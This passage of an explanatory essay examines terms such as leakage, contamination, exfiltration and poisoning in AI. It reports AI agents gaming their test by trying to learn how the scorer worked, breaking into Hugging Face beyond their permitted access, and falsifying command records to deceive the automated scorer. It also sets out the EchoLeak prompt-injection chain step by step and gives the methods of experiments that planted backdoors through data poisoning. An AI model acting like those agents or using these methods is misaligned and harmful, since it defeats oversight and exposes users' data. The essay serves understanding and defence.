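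OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, which is a separate problem from contamination. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied the fixes from the projects' own change histories during the test.

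Filtering the training data would not have prevented that copying. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes removing the later history from each project and cutting off network access so that models can't look up the human fix. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls such lookups "solution contamination", although nothing has entered training. The OpenAI agents' search for private grading code in July 2026 was a more serious case of the same kind.

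### How much a score owes to contamination

OpenAI showed that models had seen some of the tasks, but did not estimate how far this had raised their scores. The arithmetic is simple if a model always solves the tasks it has seen. Suppose it knows a fifth of the tasks in advance and can solve half of the rest:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

The model scores 60%, ten points above its true ability of 50%. An uncontaminated model that solves 55% of all the questions ranks below it, even though it is better.

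Dropping the known tasks corrects the score to 50%, which is right in this example. Marking them all wrong gives 40%, which is too low because the model would have solved some of them without having seen them in training. Dropping them can also mislead, because easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear in training data, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). If the model could have solved 80% of the known tasks, which make up a fifth of the test, without having seen them, its score without contamination would be 56%, and contamination would have added only four points.

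*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies the stricter correction to four models that have not been trained as chatbots. After each model answered a test question, the experimenters let it keep writing. Some models recited the next questions in the test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and reproduced a typing error. With every recited item marked wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

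The recitation is strong evidence that ERNIE's training data included the tests. The adjusted scores are weaker evidence of its ability. ERNIE had solved all the HumanEval problems, so its adjusted score of 3.66% is the share that it didn't recite. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the adjustment cuts its score from 91% to 17%. But the published figures imply that it solved about 86% of the problems it didn't recite, compared with 92% of those it did. Either it could solve most of these problems without training on them, or its training data also included the ones it didn't recite.

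An experiment can separate these explanations. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. He trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the rest, then compared the two copies on every task. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, from about 25%. So a model may see an answer many times in training and still usually get it wrong, and the assumption that known tasks are "always solved" is a worst case. The effect also varied threefold between models and types of task, so subtracting a standard amount will not correct a contaminated score.

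### Leakage measured in bits

Cryptographers use "leakage" to mean how much an observation reveals about a secret. The observation may be a program's output, its running time or the power that a chip consumes. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, starts from the rule that the information leaked is the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty.

An eight-bit secret is a number from 0 to 255. If all 256 values are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If an eavesdropper can work out the last three bits from a chip's power use, 32 possible values remain. The uncertainty is then log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so the chip has leaked three bits. The eavesdropper's chance of guessing the secret on the first try has risen from 1 in 256 to 1 in 32.

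The number of bits leaked can be a poor guide to the danger. In one of Smith's examples, scaled down to an eight-bit secret, a program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints 1.

| What the eavesdropper learns | Average leakage | Chance of a correct first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.4% |
| The last three bits | 3 bits | 3.1% |
| The whole secret if it is a multiple of eight, otherwise only that it isn't | 1.17 bits | 12.9% |

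The last program leaks less than half as much as the chip on average, but leaves the secret four times as easy to guess. The average uses Shannon entropy, which *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) explains as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the secret. Smith prefers min-entropy, which depends only on the chance of a correct first guess. The program leaks log₂ 33 (about 5.04) bits by that measure, and the chip still leaks three.

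Some leakage in this sense is unavoidable. A password checker that rejects a wrong guess rules out one possible password. For an eight-bit password, this leaks about 0.006 bits of information, which is too little to report as an incident.

### One phrase in a risk register

Suppose the insurer's risk register, its list of what could go wrong and who must deal with it, has the entry "Data leakage in claims model: high". At least three teams could reasonably think the entry was their responsibility, or that it was another team's.

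| What the writer meant | Who should act | What they should do first |
|---|---|---|
| Test claims got into the training data | Data scientists | Split the data again, retrain and retest |
| The model can reproduce customers' letters | Privacy staff | Review which personal data the model can output |
| Claims files are on a public server | Security staff | Close the access and find out who downloaded them |

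If security staff handle an entry about test claims that reached the training data, they will search the access logs and find nothing, while the insurer keeps relying on a detector that doesn't work. It is worse if data scientists handle an entry about exposed files, because the files stay public while the data scientists reorganize the dataset.

The news aggregator PulseAugur mixes up two meanings of leakage in *Princeton study finds data leakage in 300 AI research papers*, which describes Kapoor and Narayanan's leakage as training on information "intended to be private or unseen". The word "unseen" is correct, but "private" refers to a different problem and could easily lead a reader to conclude that hundreds of scientists had exposed their subjects' records.

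### Whether to say "contamination" instead

People who test language models have largely replaced "leakage" with "contamination", which avoids this confusion. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, uses "data contamination" for test items in training and "privacy leakage" for the exposure of personal data.

The term "contamination" covers only part of the problem. IBM's *What is data leakage in machine learning?* treats "train-test contamination" as one kind of leakage, alongside target leakage. In its example of target leakage, a model learns to detect card fraud from a column that records whether the bank later reversed the payment. No test data entered that model's training, so a check for contamination alone would miss the problem. Such a check would also miss temporal leakage and a test without borderline cases.

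"Contamination" is not a settled term either. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses it to include training on questions from the same source as the test, even if none of them is in the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* excludes that practice from "benchleaking" and calls it "benchmaxxing". By the wider definition, the insurer's fraud detector would be contaminated even after a perfect split, because its training and test claims come from the same source. Using the same source for both is how a fair test of the detector should work. It is a problem for a language model only because people read its benchmark score as a measure of general ability.

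It is better to keep both "leakage" and "contamination" and qualify them. "Evaluation leakage" can cover all of Kapoor and Narayanan's types, and "benchmark contamination" can mean that test items were in the training data. Singh's word "exposure" is useful when we know that a model saw an item but not whether this changed its answer. Exposure will often be the most anyone can establish, because a review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no method of detecting contamination that was reliable in all conditions.

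The remedies for contamination also make the security sense of "leak" relevant again, because some of them depend on keeping tests secret. OpenAI advises people who publish benchmarks to protect them with passwords and to include marker text so that developers can filter the benchmarks out of training data. It is also investing in private tests. If an employee posts a private test's questions online, the questions have leaked in the security sense, and evaluation leakage follows if a crawler collects them for a training set.

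## Exfiltration by an AI system: EchoLeak and the Hugging Face incident

Keeping test material private doesn't help if the AI system under test breaks in and takes it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets, and copied private files connected with their test. The agents moved the data themselves, whereas in the earlier cases people did, when Ding uploaded Google's documents and researchers wrote the queries that recovered weights and novels.

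The same is true of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that security researchers disclosed in June 2025. But an EchoLeak attack needed a person who wanted the data, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted Hugging Face's files.

### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their employer's material. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, and gives the model whatever looks relevant along with the question. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches those emails too.

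Suppose the insurer's staff use Copilot. An attack of this kind has four steps:

1. A stranger emails a claims handler. The message includes sentences that a model may follow as instructions.
2. Some days later, the handler asks Copilot about flood claims. Copilot retrieves the stranger's email together with an internal claims file, and the model receives both as one text.
3. The model follows the stranger's sentences. It picks a sensitive detail out of the text and writes it into a web address in its reply, as if a picture were stored there.
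4. The handler's browser requests the picture automatically. The address is part of the request, so the stranger's server receives the detail.

The people who found the flaw called it "zero-click" because the handler never clicks on anything, although someone has to ask a question that brings up the email. As with a system prompt, the data is too small to be detected by monitoring outgoing traffic.

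*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, got past three of Microsoft's protections. Microsoft screened incoming text for hidden instructions, removed links to outside sites from replies, and limited the sites from which the page could load pictures. In its demonstration, the team could obtain anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had fetched, but not the company's other files.

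Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It told the researchers that no customers had been affected. Ravia nevertheless warned readers that their organisations had very likely been at risk. Both statements can be true, because an organisation can be at risk from a flaw that nobody uses against it. EchoLeak is not known to have leaked any customer's data.

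EchoLeak was also less novel than the publicity suggested. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that also began with an email and ended with private data in a web address. That attack required the employee to click a link, and EchoLeak was new in removing that step. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Ravia's post, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products (Willison, 2025).

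### Five names for one chain

The people who found the flaw named it EchoLeak and described the result as data exfiltration. Microsoft titled its notice "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", according to the references in Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025). The study calls the flaw a prompt injection vulnerability that enabled exfiltration. Ravia accepts "prompt injection" as the best existing category but proposes a narrower one, "LLM scope violation", for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent.

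| Name | Part of the chain it describes | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A stranger's text works as an instruction | Screen incoming text |
| LLM scope violation | The stranger's text determines what happens to internal data | Keep text from outside from drawing on internal files |
| Exfiltration | The data travels to the stranger's server | Block requests to outside servers |
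| Information disclosure | Somebody without authority can learn the data | None in particular; it tells customers what is at stake |
| Leak | The data ends up in the wrong place | Find the hole, wherever it is |

Microsoft's one-line description covers more of the chain than its title because it includes a cause, an actor and a result. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft as saying that "AI command injection" lets an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network". Ravia's conclusion that the attack compromises Copilot's "data integrity" is less careful, because the demonstration breached confidentiality but changed none of the company's files.

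Ravia defends the new term by comparing it with the history of buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows in the stack, one region of memory, they could design a specific defence against them, the "stack canary", a marker value that the program checks for damage. Ravia hopes that "scope violation" will lead to a similarly specific defence. His company was selling one, which is a reason for some caution, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A filter for prompt injection has to recognise malicious instructions, which can look just like ordinary requests to a colleague, whereas a rule about scope only has to check where each piece of text came from.

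Such a rule would also catch legitimate requests. If a broker emails the insurer to ask for the excess on a client's policy, the handler may well want Copilot to read the email, look in the internal file and draft an answer. Text from outside then directs the use of internal data, with the handler's approval. Ravia's definition allows for this by requiring the user's consent, but a handler who has to approve fifty such requests a day will probably stop reading them.

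Willison recommends looking instead at a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. An attack needs all three, so removing any one of them prevents it. An office assistant would be of little use without private data, and not much more useful if it ignored every email from outside. Removing its way to send data out reduces its usefulness least, which favours "exfiltration" as the most practical of the five names.

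*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that arose when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request that carried the data out came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

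The same paper reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both classed it as information disclosure and agreed that an attacker needed no special permissions.

### The confused deputy

The idea behind Ravia's new category is much older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a company that charged customers to use its computers and offered them a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

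Customers had no right to access the billing records. But the compiler let them name a file for its debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write to that file, then let it overwrite the records. Hardy called the compiler a **confused deputy** because it served both the company and the customer, and used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request.

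Copilot was in the same position in the EchoLeak demonstration. It had the employee's permission to read internal files and used it to carry out a stranger's request. Ravia compares this to Unix programs that run with more permissions than the person who starts them has. Because the employee was entitled to read the file, no access check failed when Copilot opened it, and an investigator who looked only for unauthorised access to the file would find none.

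Hardy solved this by making the customer hand over a permission together with the file name. A customer with no permission for the billing file would have nothing to hand over, and the request would fail. This is difficult to copy inside a language model, which has no reliable way to attach a different permission to each sentence it receives. But the software around the model can identify where each passage came from. It could, for example, block anything from loading from an outside server whenever an outsider's email is in the context. The employee would miss a few pictures, but the block would work even if the model followed all of the stranger's instructions.

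### What the agents took from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the benchmark ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent, meaning a model that can run commands and work on its own for long periods, had to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

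Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Its technical report describes what the agents obtained:

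| What they obtained | What they did with it |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online | Used them to get started and shared them on the message board |
| Credentials for Hugging Face's own systems | Used them to reach further systems |
| Four private code repositories | Downloaded them |
| A 16-megabyte private archive from CyberGym, a related benchmark | Encrypted it and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset |
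| A 731-megabyte private CyberGym file | Downloaded it from a user's account |
| Rows from private datasets | Copied some of them into a public dataset |

Hugging Face said the only customer assets the agents accessed were "challenge solutions stored in five datasets" (quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). This statement is consistent with the table if the code and system credentials count as the company's own property.

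The word "stolen" can mislead here. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI as saying that its AI had used stolen credentials. The technical report says that the first credentials were publicly exposed, and that one agent found 14 of them in a public dataset. These had leaked before any agent used them, so their owners could have prevented some of the trouble by replacing them. The agents did take the later credentials from Hugging Face's systems.

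The archive is harder to classify. Exfiltration usually means moving data to a place the taker controls, but here the agents put a private file into a public part of the victim's own platform. The file left the private system without permission, which meets NIST's definition. Anyone could have downloaded the pieces, though only someone with the key could have read them. The dataset rows are easier to classify, because they had leaked in every ordinary sense once the agents copied them into a public dataset.

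"Exfiltration" also leaves out much of what the agents did. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets. They also changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed before it reached any product. These acts threatened integrity as well as confidentiality. "Intrusion" describes them better, and Hugging Face used that word in its first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

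Hugging Face published the notice on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it or which model they ran on. It reported "unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials, and said it had found no tampering with public models. A company can report "unauthorised access" without knowing who was responsible or why they did it. It seldom knows either in the first week of an investigation, so the term is safer than "theft".

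According to OpenAI's account, the agents took other people's credentials, code and test files from Hugging Face. The incident was not **self-exfiltration**, in which a model copies its own weights to a place outside its developer's control. A model that did this could keep running after its developer shut down the original.

### What motive the investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

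The benchmark's designers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and they soon worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked and therefore how to fool it.

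OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have cheated and received full marks without the attack, by submitting the flags they had calculated.

OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently. It says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks. The files they took included solutions, which suggests that they wanted the answers, and some of the roughly 700 agents may well have. The transcripts are better evidence of motive than the list of files, because the same file can be useful to an agent that wants the answers and to one that wants to see how answers are marked.

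The transcripts have weaknesses too. There were far too many to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, analyse most of them. They found that its analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and they warn that this model may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

The investigators also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. Some also falsified entries in the record of the commands they had run. These entries appear in about 7% of the transcripts, and all were small tests. In every case the investigators saw, the stated reason was to deceive the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI, although in a human suspect such falsification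 would be strong evidence of a guilty mind.

### Theft or exfiltration

Ding's conviction for theft depended on what he had intended. That test is hard to apply to the agents, because a model is not a legal person and can't be charged with a crime. A company can be charged, but usually based on what its people did and intended, and no account of the incident suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face's files. American hacking law is hard to apply for the same reason, since it punishes people who access a computer intentionally.

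In everyday speech, "theft" fits somewhat better. The agents planned for days, knew that the files were private, and took them for a purpose. If a group of students broke into an examiner's office to study the marking scheme, most people would call it stealing, even if the students had no interest in the answers. A security report can't settle whether agents have intentions in the sense that students do, and it doesn't need to, because "exfiltration", in NIST's sense of an unauthorised transfer, describes the event either way. OpenAI uses the verb "exfiltrate" in its report.

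OpenAI also writes that "the actions of the models were unintended". The company did not intend them, but a quick reader might think the agents acted by accident. An accidental transfer needs a different response from one that hundreds of agents coordinated for days. "Exfiltration by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had not intended" is longer but avoids this misreading.

If anyone had exploited the EchoLeak flaw, a prosecutor would have had an easier case than in the Hugging Face incident. Copilot would have moved the data, but there is always a person behind a confused deputy. Here it would have been whoever wrote the email, and that person's intention would have been the one that mattered. The agents in the July incident had no such person behind them, only each other's messages and a test that many of them could not pass honestly.

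OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing traffic from its test environments, the response that the word "exfiltration" suggests. It also shut down the research model and planned changes to training and to the monitoring of agents' reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better barriers would have been enough to fix a leak, but they are only part of the fix when the system behind them spends days looking for a way through.

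### How California assigns responsibility

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A public nuisance is, roughly, a condition that endangers or obstructs the community, such as a factory polluting a river. Under these laws, the state doesn't have to prove theft, or show that anyone wanted the files or that the agents had intentions at all. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous.

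The complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", treating the company as the attacker and the agents as its means. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

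These are allegations that no court has yet judged, but OpenAI's own report supports part of the argument about foreseeability:

- On 13 May an agent in training used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file it needed.
- On 26 May other agents used such credentials to create a repository there. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission.
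- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail.
- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In its defence, it had fixed the weakness it knew about and reported it to the software's maker, and the agents then got out through a different, previously unknown one. OpenAI adds that the managers responsible for handling incidents had not understood why the message board mattered.

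OpenAI could hardly have predicted this particular flaw, so it seems fairer to ask whether it should have expected its agents to exploit some unknown flaw. The company was measuring how well its models could find such flaws, and agents had already left their test environment and used other people's Hugging Face credentials. A plan for containing skilled attackers also has to allow for flaws that nobody has found yet.

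The two sides also differ over how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that its staff connected this with Hugging Face's public notice the next day. The attack had ended a week earlier.

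## Poisoning of training data and of what a model reads

In poisoning, an attacker puts something into a system, whereas in most of the cases so far information came out of one. A fraudster who slips false claims into the insurer's collection of old claims can change what its fraud detector learns. A fraudster can also tamper with the documents that the insurer's chatbot reads while it works, which leaves the model itself unchanged. People in AI security call both acts poisoning, but NIST's definition covers only the first.

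### Ways to poison a model's training

Poisoning is older than language models. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which researchers trained a spam filter on junk messages full of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages.

That attack made the filter worse for everyone, and NIST calls this availability poisoning. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer in a few chosen cases, such as claims from one garage. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden response to a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch on an image. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor.

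In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training examples, while in model poisoning the attacker controls the model itself. For example, a supplier could publish a free model with a backdoor, and the backdoor could remain after the insurer downloads the model and trains it further on its own claims.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Language models are exposed to data poisoning because developers train them on text that anyone can put online. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using what was then the largest experiment of its kind. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the project.

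The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. It used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained each configuration three times, which made 72 models.

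Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team wanted the model to learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Anthropic suggests that someone could place such a trigger on a website to make models useless when they read the page.

To measure success, the team gave each model 300 pieces of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough for a reader to notice.

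The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor also tended to appear after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

Two further experiments supported this finding. In one, the team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

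### Why a fixed number changes the threat model

Poisoned documents in the main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. The table shows how many such documents an attacker would need under the old assumption, and what share of the training data 250 of them make up.

| Model | Training text | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
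| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, developers can't make it harder simply by collecting more text. More text gives the attacker more places to plant the same few hundred documents. The attacker in the threat model can then be one person with some web pages, rather than an organisation able to fill a measurable part of the web.

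The fixed number also makes filtering less reassuring. If an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents, a filter that removes 99% of them still lets 250 through.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty was always getting text into the training data at all. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that step is for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They simulated the comments on saved copies of pages, so as not to harm real sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

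- 3.4% of crawled pages have a comment section.
- 71.9% of planted comments survive when software extracts the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents pass the filters for language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%, or one page in 750. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training data would therefore have to try to comment on nearly 200,000 pages, which is a lot of work for a person but feasible for automated commenting software. Text in advertisements did not reach the training data, because the crawlers don't capture it.

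Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes gibberish, which would have stopped the 250-document attack, but keeps the substance of about two-thirds of planted false claims.

Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves, so their experiment doesn't measure this difficulty. They also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. They left open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that writing gibberish is very different from sending private data to an attacker, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading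 ones.

### Later results

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company.

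With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent obeyed the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. Over 32 attempts, a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure if it were the same for every request. The two smaller models reached 51.9% and 13.1%. Ordinary tests revealed neither the backdoor nor the poison, because poisoned models scored as well as clean ones.

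The most effective documents stated the behaviour as a fact, for instance in a programmer's note that files at a certain path now require the script. Documents that demonstrated it by imitating conversations with an agent achieved only 3.2%. Notes like the programmer's are also harder to filter out, because they look like ordinary technical writing.

However, a share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger (a string of unusual punctuation), the success rate was 1.4% in a single run. So the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to this behaviour. Hu and colleagues' results also can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters here, because all their models trained on the same amount of text, so changing one changed the other.

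Larger models were more vulnerable in that experiment, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a milder poison. They planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because instruction training often touches on opinions and recommendations but would hardly ever involve a backdoor's trigger.

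Even the number of poisoned documents is not always the right measure, because adding clean documents can strengthen the effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

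Their explanation is that number lists and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can't learn from those examples alone which of the two goes with the hidden preference for German. It learns from the clean lists that the preference goes with the name. A developer who tested the 5,000 lists separately would have found nothing wrong with them, then created the backdoor by mixing them with good data.

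The poisoned share of the training data still matters when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much poisoning raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was approximately Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker can't cause that kind of damage with 250 documents, because every clean document teaches the model the opposite, whereas few, if any, teach it what to do after a strange trigger.

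### One planted document under two definitions

NIST's glossary defines poisoning attacks as ones in which an adversary "interferes with a model during its training stage" by inserting malicious data or modifying the training process. MITRE's ATLAS includes those attacks but also uses the word for attacks that don't change the model's weights. One is RAG Poisoning, named after retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of searching a collection of documents and giving the results to the model. Others involve tampering with an agent's memory, its conversation or the tools it uses.

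Suppose a dishonest garage publishes a page stating that the insurer pays the garage's invoices without inspection. A crawler might collect the page for the training data of the developer's next model, or an employee might save it among the files that the insurer's chatbot searches. ATLAS classifies both as poisoning, but only the first fits the definition in NIST's glossary.

| | The page enters the training data | The page enters the chatbot's files |
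|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights | The text the model receives with certain questions |
| How many pages it takes | Probably hundreds | Sometimes one |
| Who gets wrong answers | Possibly every company that uses the model | People at the insurer whose questions bring up the page |
| How long the effect lasts | Until further training wears it away or the developer replaces the model | Until somebody deletes the page |
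| How to find the cause | Search billions of documents, or test the model for an effect nobody has described | Look up which documents the chatbot retrieved |
| How to remove it | Repair or retrain the model | Delete the page and any copies |

If the garage takes its page off the web, a model already trained on it will not change, but the chatbot will stop repeating the claim once it can no longer retrieve the page. An agent that has saved a note in its memory that this garage's invoices need no inspection may go on approving them until someone clears the note. The effect of a poisoned conversation usually ends with the conversation. A tampered tool, such as a price checker that returns false repair costs, misleads the agent until someone fixes it.

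Investigators also have very different amounts to examine in the two kinds of poisoning. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that examines only the documents retrieved for one question, which numbered between 5 and 20 in tests, so the number of poisoned documents elsewhere in the collection doesn't affect it. For a poisoned model, Vassilev and colleagues list methods that try to reconstruct the trigger, inspect the model's internal workings or trace bad behaviour back to particular training examples. Researchers developed most backdoor defences for image classifiers, and many assume a trigger with a fixed pattern, which the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment didn't have.

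### The case for each definition

The best argument for NIST's narrow definition is practical. If someone reports that "the model has been poisoned" when the problem is a page it reads, a company may withdraw a sound model instead of deleting the page. The opposite mistake is worse, because a company that only deletes a page may keep using a model with a backdoor. The definition also matches the one in the EU's AI Act, and it separates control of the training data from control of the documents a model reads in use. An attacker needs different access for each.

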